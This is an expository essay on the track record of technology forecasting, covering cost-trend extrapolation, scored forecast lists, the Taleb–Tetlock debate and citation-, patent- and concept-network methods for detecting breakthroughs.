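If K = 0.15, m = 20 and τ = 10, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.58. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, the actual cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast.

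Farmer and Lafond estimated the value of 0.15 for solar modules, whose cost had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. If a product with that record costs $100 today, the forecast for ten years' time is $37, with a two-in-three chance that the cost will be between $21 and $66. That range is wide, but it would still be quite useful to someone deciding whether to build a factory. A longer record would narrow it only a little, because the forecaster could not predict the next ten years' shocks even with centuries of data.

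When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on real prices, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. They found that shocks tend to persist, so one disappointing year often follows another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the observed errors well. Their corrected formula raises the factor in the example from 1.8 to about 2.2.

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer, polyester fibre and DNA sequencing. They made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the five most recent yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Actual progress was slightly slower than predicted at the longest horizons, where they had the least data.

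Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53, had a K of 0.83, so a typical shock multiplied or divided its cost by about 2.3 in a year.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out, so the results may make extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been in practice. But experts also misjudged nuclear power, and for several decades their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

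### Technologies with no trend yet

This method requires several years of price data, so it cannot be used for a technology that does not yet exist. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Once solar cells had been on sale for a while, their past prices were a useful guide to later ones, but nobody could have predicted the invention of solar cells from the price of coal, which has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

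Very large jumps are also practically impossible under the model. The atomic bomb multiplied explosive power for a given weight by more than 2,000. If explosives had a K of 0.15, that would be a shock of about 50 standard deviations, with a negligible chance of occurring in the lifetime of the universe. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than the model predicts. But their data cover products that were already on the market, and a new physical effect is likely to appear first in a different product with its own record.

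Extrapolation works best for technologies that are already too familiar to be black swans. Forecasts of less familiar technologies have to rely on people's judgment, and people's track records are much harder to score.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with experience in science and industry to judge how the list had turned out.

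*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how judges scored 100 forecasts. Each judge rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

The best forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

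About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with at most 50 per cent in each of the other eight fields. Albright thinks this is because computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and people could already see the trend in 1967. No comparable trend pointed to hibernation. That explanation fits the evidence from prices, although some of the computing forecasts were also fairly safe, since many large companies already had a computer in 1967.

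Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that for each of their 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. They may have expected at least 90 of the innovations to happen, or only thought that most of them had a good chance.

Muehlhauser finds a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which the book describes as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83 per cent, so if everything on the main list was more likely than that, at least 83 of the 100 should have come true. On either reading of the clue, a 45 per cent success rate shows very poor calibration.

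The list had some value despite its poor calibration. An investor who had known in 1967 that about half of these ideas would work, and that the ones in computing were the most likely to, would have done well. But it is hard to say how much credit Kahn and Wiener deserve, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same 100 ideas.

Earlier forecasters had a similar record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise 1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists were no better than anyone else at predicting developments in their own field. People were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. The histories of the computer, the internet and the laser show the same pattern.

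### Horizons and methods

Kahn and Wiener's judges had to decide only whether an innovation had come, not whether it came on time. Researchers at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, were stricter and counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

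The group first applied this rule to technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones and were best at predicting when something would happen, though forecasts by experts were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened.

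*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended the work to other subjects and to horizons of at least ten years. Mullins's team found 761 usable forecasts in 16 documents and could check 435 of them. Of those, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded under the 30 per cent rule. Technology forecasts succeeded about as often as the rest (47 of 128), and economic forecasts succeeded least often (17 of 91).

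This time longer forecasts did no worse. The success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. But the rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a 30-year one, so similar success rates do not mean that people could date distant events as accurately as near ones.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarises two assessments of predictions made in 1999 by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions. His predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. Among those for 2019, false or mostly false predictions outnumbered true or mostly true ones by almost three to one. The longer horizon may not explain all of this decline in accuracy, because the two sets contained different predictions.

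Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert forecasts only 16 per cent. The low figure for experts may reflect a single document more than experts in general, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 1964. Some of RAND's predictions were so odd that the researchers suspected they had misunderstood them. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

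Mullins also concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess. She estimates that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time, assuming that guesses and events are spread evenly over certain ranges of years. But the expert forecasts succeeded less often than that. Her statistical test only checked whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method was better. The evidence that quantitative trends beat guessing is much stronger, if one accepts the 21 per cent figure, which Muehlhauser, whose employer commissioned the study, does not find convincing.

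### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two managers at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports the highest success rate. It examines 81 forecasts for 2020 that five authors, one of them a novelist, made in the 1990s. Ten senior Army scientists scored only the forecasts in their own fields, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each forecast had at least four judges. The average score was 0.76.

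Kott and Perconti's standard was much easier to meet than Mullins's. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had demonstrated a complete and tested system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. They ignored how early the system had appeared and whether any army had adopted it. They had good reason to ignore adoption, since armies may not buy a weapon until they need it, but this means that 0.76 measures capability rather than adoption. They also had to remove the qualifications from the original forecasts, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available".

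Forecasts about information technologies (sensors, electronic warfare and command systems) again did better than the rest, averaging 0.87 compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets did worst, at 0.50.

Disagreement between two authors explains part of that last result. Only nine forecasts concern physical technologies, and four of them form two nearly contradictory pairs. One author said that electromagnetic guns would be working on aircraft and the other said that they would not, and the two also disagreed about lasers. About half of these four forecasts had to be wrong. But if one forecast in each pair was right, leaving out all four would raise the average for physical technologies only to about 0.67, so most of the gap would remain.

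Predictions about information technology were more accurate than predictions about other technologies in the forecasts from 1967, the military forecasts of the 1990s and the Tauri Group's first study, where the advantage was for computers and robots. This is probably the most reliable finding in this literature, but it is less clear whether the pattern will last. If Albright is right about the cause, forecasters do well with computers only as long as the trends in cost and performance continue.

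### Three science fiction writers

A common objection to scored records is that people choose forecasters who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky tried to avoid this when he was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also funded Mullins's study. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score only the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories.

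Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction for predictions about technology and its effects. They marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (people generally knew it already) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). Karnofsky's figures cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
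| All predictions, leaving out ambiguous ones | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| All predictions, counting ambiguous ones as wrong | 23 of 66 (35%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| Predictions about what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult predictions (4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents and books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

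Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" at prediction. Karnofsky is impressed by Asimov's record, less so by Clarke's and not at all by Heinlein's. Heinlein's few correct predictions included that nobody would travel through time.

The differences between the writers are based on small numbers of predictions. Asimov's 73 per cent for technological capabilities is based on 15, and Arb found another eight too ambiguous to score. Most of the predictions also had no date. Arb usually gave these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so a prediction could be marked wrong for missing a deadline the writer hadn't set.

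### What the scores depend on

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast may be right if wide access means thousands of people, but it was decades too early if it means billions. Vagueness usually benefits the forecaster, because a sympathetic judge can find some way in which the forecast came true. Excluding vague forecasts avoids this problem but leaves a sample of unusually careful ones.

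Scorers also have a lot of discretion. Albright's eight judges differed widely on how many of the same 100 forecasts had come true. In 1964 Clarke predicted that a person might one day do business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb first rated this a difficult prediction, then lowered its difficulty to 3, a change Karnofsky disagrees with.

Researchers can rely less on one person's discretion by having several people score each forecast independently, and they can publish the scores to make them easier to check. Hindsight can still bias the scores. Someone who has carried a smartphone for years may find it hard to judge how strange the idea of one sounded in 1964.

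Selection also affects the results, because researchers can score only forecasts that somebody kept, and people are more likely to keep and reprint those that came true. Mullins reduced this bias by choosing whole documents rather than individual forecasts, but her team could not check 43 per cent of the usable forecasts. If things that never happened leave fewer records than things that did, the unchecked forecasts probably include a higher share of failures than the checked ones.

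Finally, a success rate means little unless we know how easy the forecasts were. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be right every time by predicting only obvious things. He would like to compare each set of forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a straight extrapolation. He looked for studies of long-range forecasts that allowed this comparison and also avoided the other problems, but found none.

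It would be a mistake to rank the studies by their percentages, because Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent and Mullins's 35 per cent come from different questions and rules. An honest researcher could probably move either figure by 20 points by choosing other questions or rules.

### The technologies nobody named

All of these studies start with a list of predictions and count how many came true. None of them counts how many of the technologies that arrived had been predicted, so a forecaster could get a perfect score and still be surprised by technologies that were not on the list.

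Suppose a forecaster named 100 technologies and 45 of them arrived. The success rate is 45 per cent, however many other technologies arrived. But if 90 important technologies arrived in that period, the forecaster anticipated half of them, and if 450 arrived, only a tenth.

Kott and Perconti did not study the technologies that forecasters missed, and they consider this the most serious limitation of their work. An army that fails to foresee a new weapon may lose a war, which is worse than wasting money on a weapon that never arrives. They recommend that researchers study these omissions too. This would be difficult because someone would have to decide which technologies were important enough to count and how specific a prediction had to be. Wells's "atomic bombs" would be a success by most standards, although he made up the method of setting them off.

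Omissions matter most for black swans, because informed people will not have listed a technology they did not expect, and leaving it out does not lower their scores.

### Taleb and Tetlock

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, measures the accuracy of forecasts by asking questions with clear answers and deadlines, requiring a probability for each one and scoring the results. In his first large project, begun in the 1980s, political experts did not do much better than simple rules. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, he found that a small group of volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently better than others, and that practice, training and teamwork helped.

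Taleb objects that a good record on yes-or-no questions is little guide to the events that matter most. He and Tetlock drew the distinction between these questions and most real decisions in a 2013 paper. A forecaster who gets a yes-or-no question wrong loses a limited number of points, whereas most real decisions can have consequences of any size. When a few extreme cases account for most of the total effect, a person can answer nearly every question correctly and still be ruined by the one they get wrong.

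Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of which inventions will succeed doesn't tell an investor whether to expect a profit, because that also depends on the size of the returns. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 inventions a 1 per cent chance of success, and exactly one succeeds. The forecast was perfectly calibrated, but an investor who put $1 into each invention loses half the money if the successful one returns $50, and ends up with five times as much if it returns $500.

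Tetlock could instead ask a series of questions, such as whether the return will exceed $10, $100 or $1,000. Together, the answers describe how large the return might be. This helps with ordinary large outcomes, but forecasts of the rarest ones are hard to check. A forecaster could underestimate a danger tenfold and still have a perfect record for years. If they give 100 events a chance of 0.1 per cent each when the real chance is 1 per cent each, there is still a 37 per cent probability that none of them will happen.

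The evidence is also weak on long-range forecasts. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project were about the next one to six months. The results that Tetlock published in 2005 as "long-term", from an earlier project, were mostly for three to five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in those results declined less over time than he had assumed from the common claim that they show experts doing no better than chance after five years. Tetlock has written that there is no evidence that forecasters can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and some lucky guesses.

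*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Both subjects change slowly, which made the task easier than predicting inventions.

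In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock accepts much of Taleb's argument. He agrees that people should prepare for surprises by building systems that can survive them. But he thinks few events are completely unimaginable, and that the consequences of a surprise often depend on later developments that people can forecast. The September 11 attacks surprised nearly everyone, yet forecasters could afterwards have estimated the chance of an American invasion of Afghanistan.

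The history of the atomic bomb supports both men. In January 1939 the key question was whether fission releases more than one neutron on average. A good forecaster might have given a useful probability for this yes-or-no question, but only someone who understood chain reactions, as Szilard did, would have known to ask it. Forecasting tournaments measure how well people answer questions they are given, so they don't test the ability to find the right question, which is much of the skill in foreseeing an invention.

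The dispute sharpened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taleb and two colleagues argued that single forecasts are useless for variables with extreme outcomes, and that people should focus instead on limiting their exposure. They accused the superforecasting programme of using sports-like tournaments to study risks that behave differently.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in "False Dichotomy Alert" (2022) that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, which required questions that could be settled quickly, and had never been meant to measure extreme risks. They saw the two approaches as complementary. Superforecasters try to detect real events without raising many false alarms, whereas Taleb will accept many false alarms to avoid a catastrophe.

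They also asked how Taleb could decide which precautions were worth their cost without judging, at least privately, how likely the disasters were. This objection is strong because a government that cannot prepare for everything must choose, and when it spends more on pandemics than on asteroids it relies on a rough probability, even if nobody writes it down. Taleb can answer that when a loss would be permanent, a government should not wait for a precise estimate. The three authors conceded that nobody knows how much their methods improve people's judgement of rare events with very large effects.

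## Finding breakthroughs in patents, papers and product records

Leo Szilard knew in 1934 which discovery to watch for, but most inventions have no one with that foresight. Several research groups have therefore searched for important inventions in the papers, patents and product catalogues that scientists and companies produce anyway. These records are dated, run to millions of entries and include inventions that nobody thought to predict.

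Researchers use the records both to recognise past breakthroughs and to detect future ones, two tasks that are easy to confuse. To detect a breakthrough beforehand, they can use only what is on record at the time. A method that is very good at recognising past breakthroughs may therefore be useless for detection, because it relies on evidence that appears only after a breakthrough has had its effect, such as how often later inventors cited it.

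### The disruption index

In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a way to measure whether a new work displaces the work it grew out of. If later authors cite a new paper and ignore the papers it cited, they presumably think it has made the older ones unnecessary. If they cite the new and the old together, the new paper has probably added to the old ones without replacing them. The index compares the two groups:

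disruption index = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later works cite only the new work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4.

The k in the formula keeps a minor paper from scoring highly. If 920 later works had cited only the predecessors, most of the field would have carried on as before, and the index would fall to 0.04.

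Researchers usually count citations over the five years after publication, so the index can't give early warning. It is also an imprecise way to recognise breakthroughs afterwards. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, give a score of 0.131 for Nobel-winning papers and 0.040 for the average paper. The Nobel score is high, because scores are so tightly bunched that a middle-ranked paper would need only another 0.082 to overtake 93 per cent of all papers. But their database holds more than 22 million papers, so the top 7 per cent includes about 1.6 million, very few of which led to a Nobel prize.

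### Whether disruptiveness is declining

In 2023 the same three researchers reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive on average over several decades. They also found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed roughly constant. The total number of works had grown enormously, so the falling average did not mean that breakthroughs had stopped.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that faulty records cause most of the decline. If a database lost the reference list of the paper in the example above, the 20 works that cited both the paper and its predecessors would seem to cite only the paper, and the 20 that cited only the predecessors would drop out of the count. The index would become 80 ÷ 80, or 1, which is the highest possible score and far above that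 of a typical Nobel winner.

If older records have more of these gaps, the average will fall as record-keeping improves, even if science has not changed. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 from the 2023 charts, although the calculations included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that a database listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

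Park and colleagues reply that their critics used a worse database. It contains about three times as many entries without references as theirs does, and around a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. The database behind the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, and it had the references for 45 of those 48. Park and colleagues add that some important works cite nothing, so deleting every entry without references will remove some real breakthroughs.

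Park and colleagues then repeated their analysis with an adjustment that Holst and colleagues had designed for entries without references. The index still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues stress that these results are statistically significant, but with more than 20 million papers almost any difference would be. The size of the fall is better evidence, since 0.082 is twice the average paper's score, but it depends on how well their model allows for changes in citation habits.

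On patents, the two teams disagree mainly about the size of the decline, because Holst and colleagues still found some decline after removing the doubtful entries. They disagree more seriously about papers, and each team has reason to defend its earlier work. A cautious reader can accept that patents have become less disruptive by this measure, but would mention the dispute when quoting the original figures for papers. Citations do not measure whether technology has become less surprising.

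### Words and chains of citations

The economist Bryan Kelly and his colleagues compare the words of patents instead of their citations. They consider a patent important if its text is unlike the patents that came before it and like those that came after:

importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

Their method gives more weight to words that few earlier patents had used, so a new technical term counts heavily in the first patents that contain it. With invented numbers, a patent whose similarity is 0.05 to earlier patents and 0.15 to later ones scores 3, while an imitation with a similarity of 0.15 to both scores 1.

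Unlike a citation count, this method works for nineteenth-century patents, which did not list the earlier patents they drew on. It is less reliable when a technology's name changes. Early work on the laser called it an "optical maser", so comparing words may miss some links to later laser patents. Later patents may also resemble an earlier one because their inventors responded to the same discovery, even if none of them had read the earlier patent.

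Kelly and his colleagues also identified a set of landmark patents. Park and colleagues calculated an average disruption index of 0.270 for the 37 that date from 1980 or later, compared with 0.123 for all patents. The index is therefore consistent with other judgements of importance on average, but a difference in averages of this size does not identify individual landmarks.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, follow knowledge through chains of citations. (This is a different Park.) They look for patents in which separate lines of development meet, and whose contents survive in later patents:

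score = persistence × paths ÷ (1 + earlier patents cited + paths)

"Paths" is the number of main lines of development that meet in the patent, and "persistence" is the extent to which later patents still depend on it. A patent that joins three lines, cites four earlier patents in its field and has a persistence of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 3 ÷ 8, or 0.3. The division stops a patent from scoring highly just because it cites many earlier patents.

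Park and Magee planted an artificial breakthrough in simulated networks of patents, and their formula ranked it among the top three patents 96 to 99 per cent of the time. This test favoured the formula, because they had defined the artificial breakthrough as a patent that combines two streams of knowledge and has a lasting influence, which is almost exactly what the formula measures. Their better test used real patents for magnetic data storage, but it covered only one technology and three patents. The formula gave high ranks to those three patents, which were for a sensor that earlier historians had called a breakthrough.

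They looked for jumps in knowledge because they doubted that anyone had reliably shown jumps in performance. AI Impacts has since published a list of performance jumps, but the distinction is still useful because a patented invention can combine ideas for the first time yet improve a product only slightly.

### Predicting the next combination

Most attempts to detect breakthroughs assume that inventions combine things that already exist. If so, a forecaster can list every possible pair of existing things and estimate which pair somebody will combine next. MacIntyre's argument against predicting radical ideas does not apply to these combinations, since the forecaster already has both concepts. However, the method misses inventions that depend on undiscovered phenomena. A list made in 1937 could not have included nuclear fission, which was discovered in 1938.

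Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, tried this with almost 8.9 million American patents issued up to 2015. The patent office had sorted them into 438 classes, which make 95,703 possible pairs. Edison's light bulb, for example, belongs to four classes, including one for electric lamps and one for shaping nonmetallic articles, which covers the filament. The researchers estimated how many patents should combine classes A and B:

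expected patents = N_A × N_B × e^(c₀ + c₁S)

N_A and N_B are the numbers of patents in each class, and S measures how often the two classes appear alongside the same other classes. The researchers estimated the constants c₀ and c₁ from pairs that inventors had already combined. Each year they converted the results into a score from 0 to 1, with the most likely pair at 1. A score above 0.68 counted as a prediction that the pair would appear together in a patent the following year.

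Kwon and colleagues call a pair suspenseful if the model predicted it at any time before it appeared, and surprising if its score was below 0.68 in the year before it appeared. A pair can be both, because its score can fall before anyone makes the combination. By 2015 inventors had combined 63,696 of the pairs, of which about 84 per cent were suspenseful and 26 per cent were surprising.

Two-thirds of all possible pairs eventually appeared, so someone who picked pairs at random and waited long enough would have been right quite often. This makes the 84 per cent weaker evidence that people could have foreseen most new combinations. Predicting when a pair would appear was much harder. There were usually around 20,000 pairs that the model had predicted but no one had yet made. Even if all 63,696 combinations had appeared between 1940 and 2015, the average would be only about 850 a year, so at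 most roughly 4 per cent of the predicted pairs could have appeared in a typical year.

Kwon and colleagues also compared how surprising technologies were with how large their effects were. Patents with long-awaited combinations were more likely than average to be among the most cited, and their market value was above average. Patents with surprising combinations did worse than average on both measures, and the most surprising were the least likely to become highly cited. This is evidence against the idea that the biggest inventions are usually the least expected, although citation and market data were available for only some of the patents.

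Averages may also hide the cases that matter most. The model failed to predict 78 of the 153 new combinations in Edison's patents and 33 of the 50 in Nikola Tesla's, both well above the overall share. Two famous inventors are too few to establish a pattern, and the model's misses are only a rough guide to what would have surprised an informed person. An engineer who had visited Edison's laboratory might have expected several of the combinations it missed.

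### Concept networks

Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, use research papers and much finer categories. Their data come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of papers labelled with concepts such as "quantum algorithm". For each year from 1990 to 2023, they drew a network of concepts related to quantum computing and linked two concepts if enough papers mentioned both. The minimum number of papers rose from two in the early 1990s to seven in 2023.

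They then calculated 59 features of the network and trained a model made of many small decision trees. One part of the model estimates whether a link will exist between one and five years later, and the other estimates how many papers will mention both concepts. One of the most useful features adds up the neighbours that two concepts share and gives more weight to the rarer ones:

similarity = sum of 1 ÷ ln(number of links), over all shared neighbours

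A shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43, while one with 1,000 links adds only 0.14. Two concepts are therefore more likely to become linked if they share a specialised neighbour than if they share one as general as "computer".

The researchers trained the method on data from earlier years and predicted links for 2022 and 2023. They report an AUC of between 0.954 and 0.967 in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

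But the model predicted links between concepts, and most links are not breakthroughs. Maillart and colleagues describe new links as precursors, only some of which will later have a large impact, and leave it to future work to check whether the predicted links lead to influential papers. For forecasts five years ahead, the most useful feature was whether the link already existed, so some of the model's success comes from predicting that researchers will keep combining ideas they already combine.

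The minimum number of papers also makes it harder to notice a strange new idea early. In 2023, the first six papers to connect two concepts would not have counted as a link, although those six would most interest a forecaster looking for such ideas.

The researchers also compared some forecasts with a book by specialists in quantum technology. Like the specialists, the model predicted stronger ties between computer architecture, quantum algorithms and quantum annealing (a method for solving optimisation problems). It also predicted stronger ties between quantum technology and "generative grammar", a theory of language. Maillart and colleagues interpret this as a sign of progress in AI. The catalogue may have filed papers on generative AI under the wrong heading, and the researchers acknowledge that any errors in the catalogue's labels carry over into their forecasts.

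### Convergence graphs

A more basic limitation of a catalogue of concepts is that a model can't use a concept until somebody adds it. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) that OpenAlex still had no terms for many of the techniques behind ChatGPT a year after its release. They therefore extract the names of technologies directly from the text of papers and patents.

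The researchers look for convergence, in which previously separate fields come to rely on the same techniques. They use a language model to break each document's statements into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "attention improves translation" would become a triple that links two technical terms. To prepare the system, they labelled 547 triples by hand in passages from a survey of large language models. They group similar terms by a method they call "noun stapling", join the triples into a graph, and track which topics increasingly appear together.

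They used 278,625 research preprints from 2017 to 2024, mostly on AI and machine learning, and 9,793 American patent applications from 2018 to 2024. They report that the system finds both established and emerging cases of convergence.

This demonstration used a technology already known to have succeeded. The researchers chose the fields that had produced large language models, trained the system on a survey of those models, and selected patent applications that mentioned them by name. An analyst in 2018 could not have done any of this. To learn whether the system gives useful warnings, someone would have to run it on many fields, including those where nothing much happened, and count how many of its alarms were false.

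### Why a good detector can be nearly always wrong

False alarms matter so much because breakthroughs are rare. Suppose that 1 pair of concepts in 1,000 leads to a breakthrough. A detector gives an alert for 90 per cent of the pairs that do and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of those that don't. For 100,000 pairs, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 90 | 10 | 100 |
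| No breakthrough | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

The detector finds nine-tenths of the breakthroughs, but only 90 of its 10,080 alerts, or about 0.9 per cent, are correct.

With these error rates, the detector would still have an excellent AUC of about 0.965 if its scores for breakthroughs and for other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. That is almost the same as the best result for concept networks. AUC compares one event with one non-event at a time, so it doesn't reflect how many more non-events there are. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

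Such a detector could still be worth having. A pair that triggers an alert is about nine times as likely to lead to a breakthrough as a pair chosen at random, and a research funder with enough staff could examine 10,080 pairs instead of 100,000 and miss only ten breakthroughs. But a minister who reorganised a national laboratory around a single alert would almost certainly be acting on a false alarm. People who publish detectors would help readers by reporting the share of alerts that came true alongside the AUC.

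### A year-by-year test on electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong's study of component catalogues is a more demanding test because it requires a probability every year and checks each one against what happened. It measures capability rather than citations, using the best performance among components on sale.

Its finding that advances are brief depends little on how large a gain counts as an advance. In the 29 capabilities the researchers selected by hand, 77.8 per cent of the episodes lasted only one observed year, and the share stayed between 72 and 83 per cent whether the threshold was a gain of about 12 per cent or a doubling.

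Short episodes are to be expected when advances are uncommon, so that share is less remarkable than it seems. In the wider set of capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong used for forecasting, an advance occurred in about 11 per cent of the years. If advances happened at random at that rate, another would follow in the next year only 11 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of episodes would last a single year. The 29 selected capabilities may have a different rate. The researchers say that their result needs to be compared with models of smooth progress and of rare events. They also warn that a missing year in the catalogue can make a slow improvement look like a single step.

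For the typical capability, only 1.46 per cent of product records came within 25 per cent of the best level reached so far, so a forecaster who followed ordinary products would have learned little about the leading ones.

M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict which of 204 capabilities would improve by more than about 26 per cent in a given year. Their simpler model used four facts about each capability's history, such as its recent progress and the time since its last advance. The fuller model added twenty market indicators, including the number of products on sale, turnover among the leading manufacturers and how quickly the runner-up was catching up. They tested both models on each year from 2005 to 2023, training them only on data from earlier years.

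The extra information made the forecasts worse, lowering the AUC by an average of 0.042 (95 per cent interval 0.015 to 0.074). Given one capability that advanced and one that did not, the fuller model would pick the one that advanced about four fewer times in 100 than the simpler model. It did worse in 15 of the 19 years. The biggest loss came in 2009, when only four capabilities advanced, but the fuller model was still worse on average without that year. A different type of model gave similar results.

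Calibration also deteriorated. When the fuller model gave probabilities between 20 and 30 per cent, the average forecast was 24 per cent, but advances occurred only 10.7 per cent of the time. Between 30 and 40 per cent, the average forecast was 34.6 per cent and advances occurred 10 per cent of the time, though this group contained only 40 forecasts. The model's more confident forecasts therefore implied two or three times as many advances as occurred.

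Even the simpler model was not much use for estimating probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an advance and 0 otherwise, so a lower score is better. The simpler model scored 0.0980 and the fuller one 0.1048. A forecast of 11 per cent for every component would have scored about 0.0975. Making that forecast would have required knowing the average rate in advance, but nothing about individual components.

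More information can hurt a forecast when there are few events to learn from. The set contains only 270 advances, and the models had as few as 55 observations to train on for the earliest forecasts. With 24 inputs, a model can easily fit coincidences in past data. M'Hamdi and Jeong also suggest that the catalogues lack the most useful facts. The catalogues contain no prices or sales quantities, and don't show what a better component would be worth to a buyer or what it would cost to redesign a product around it. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

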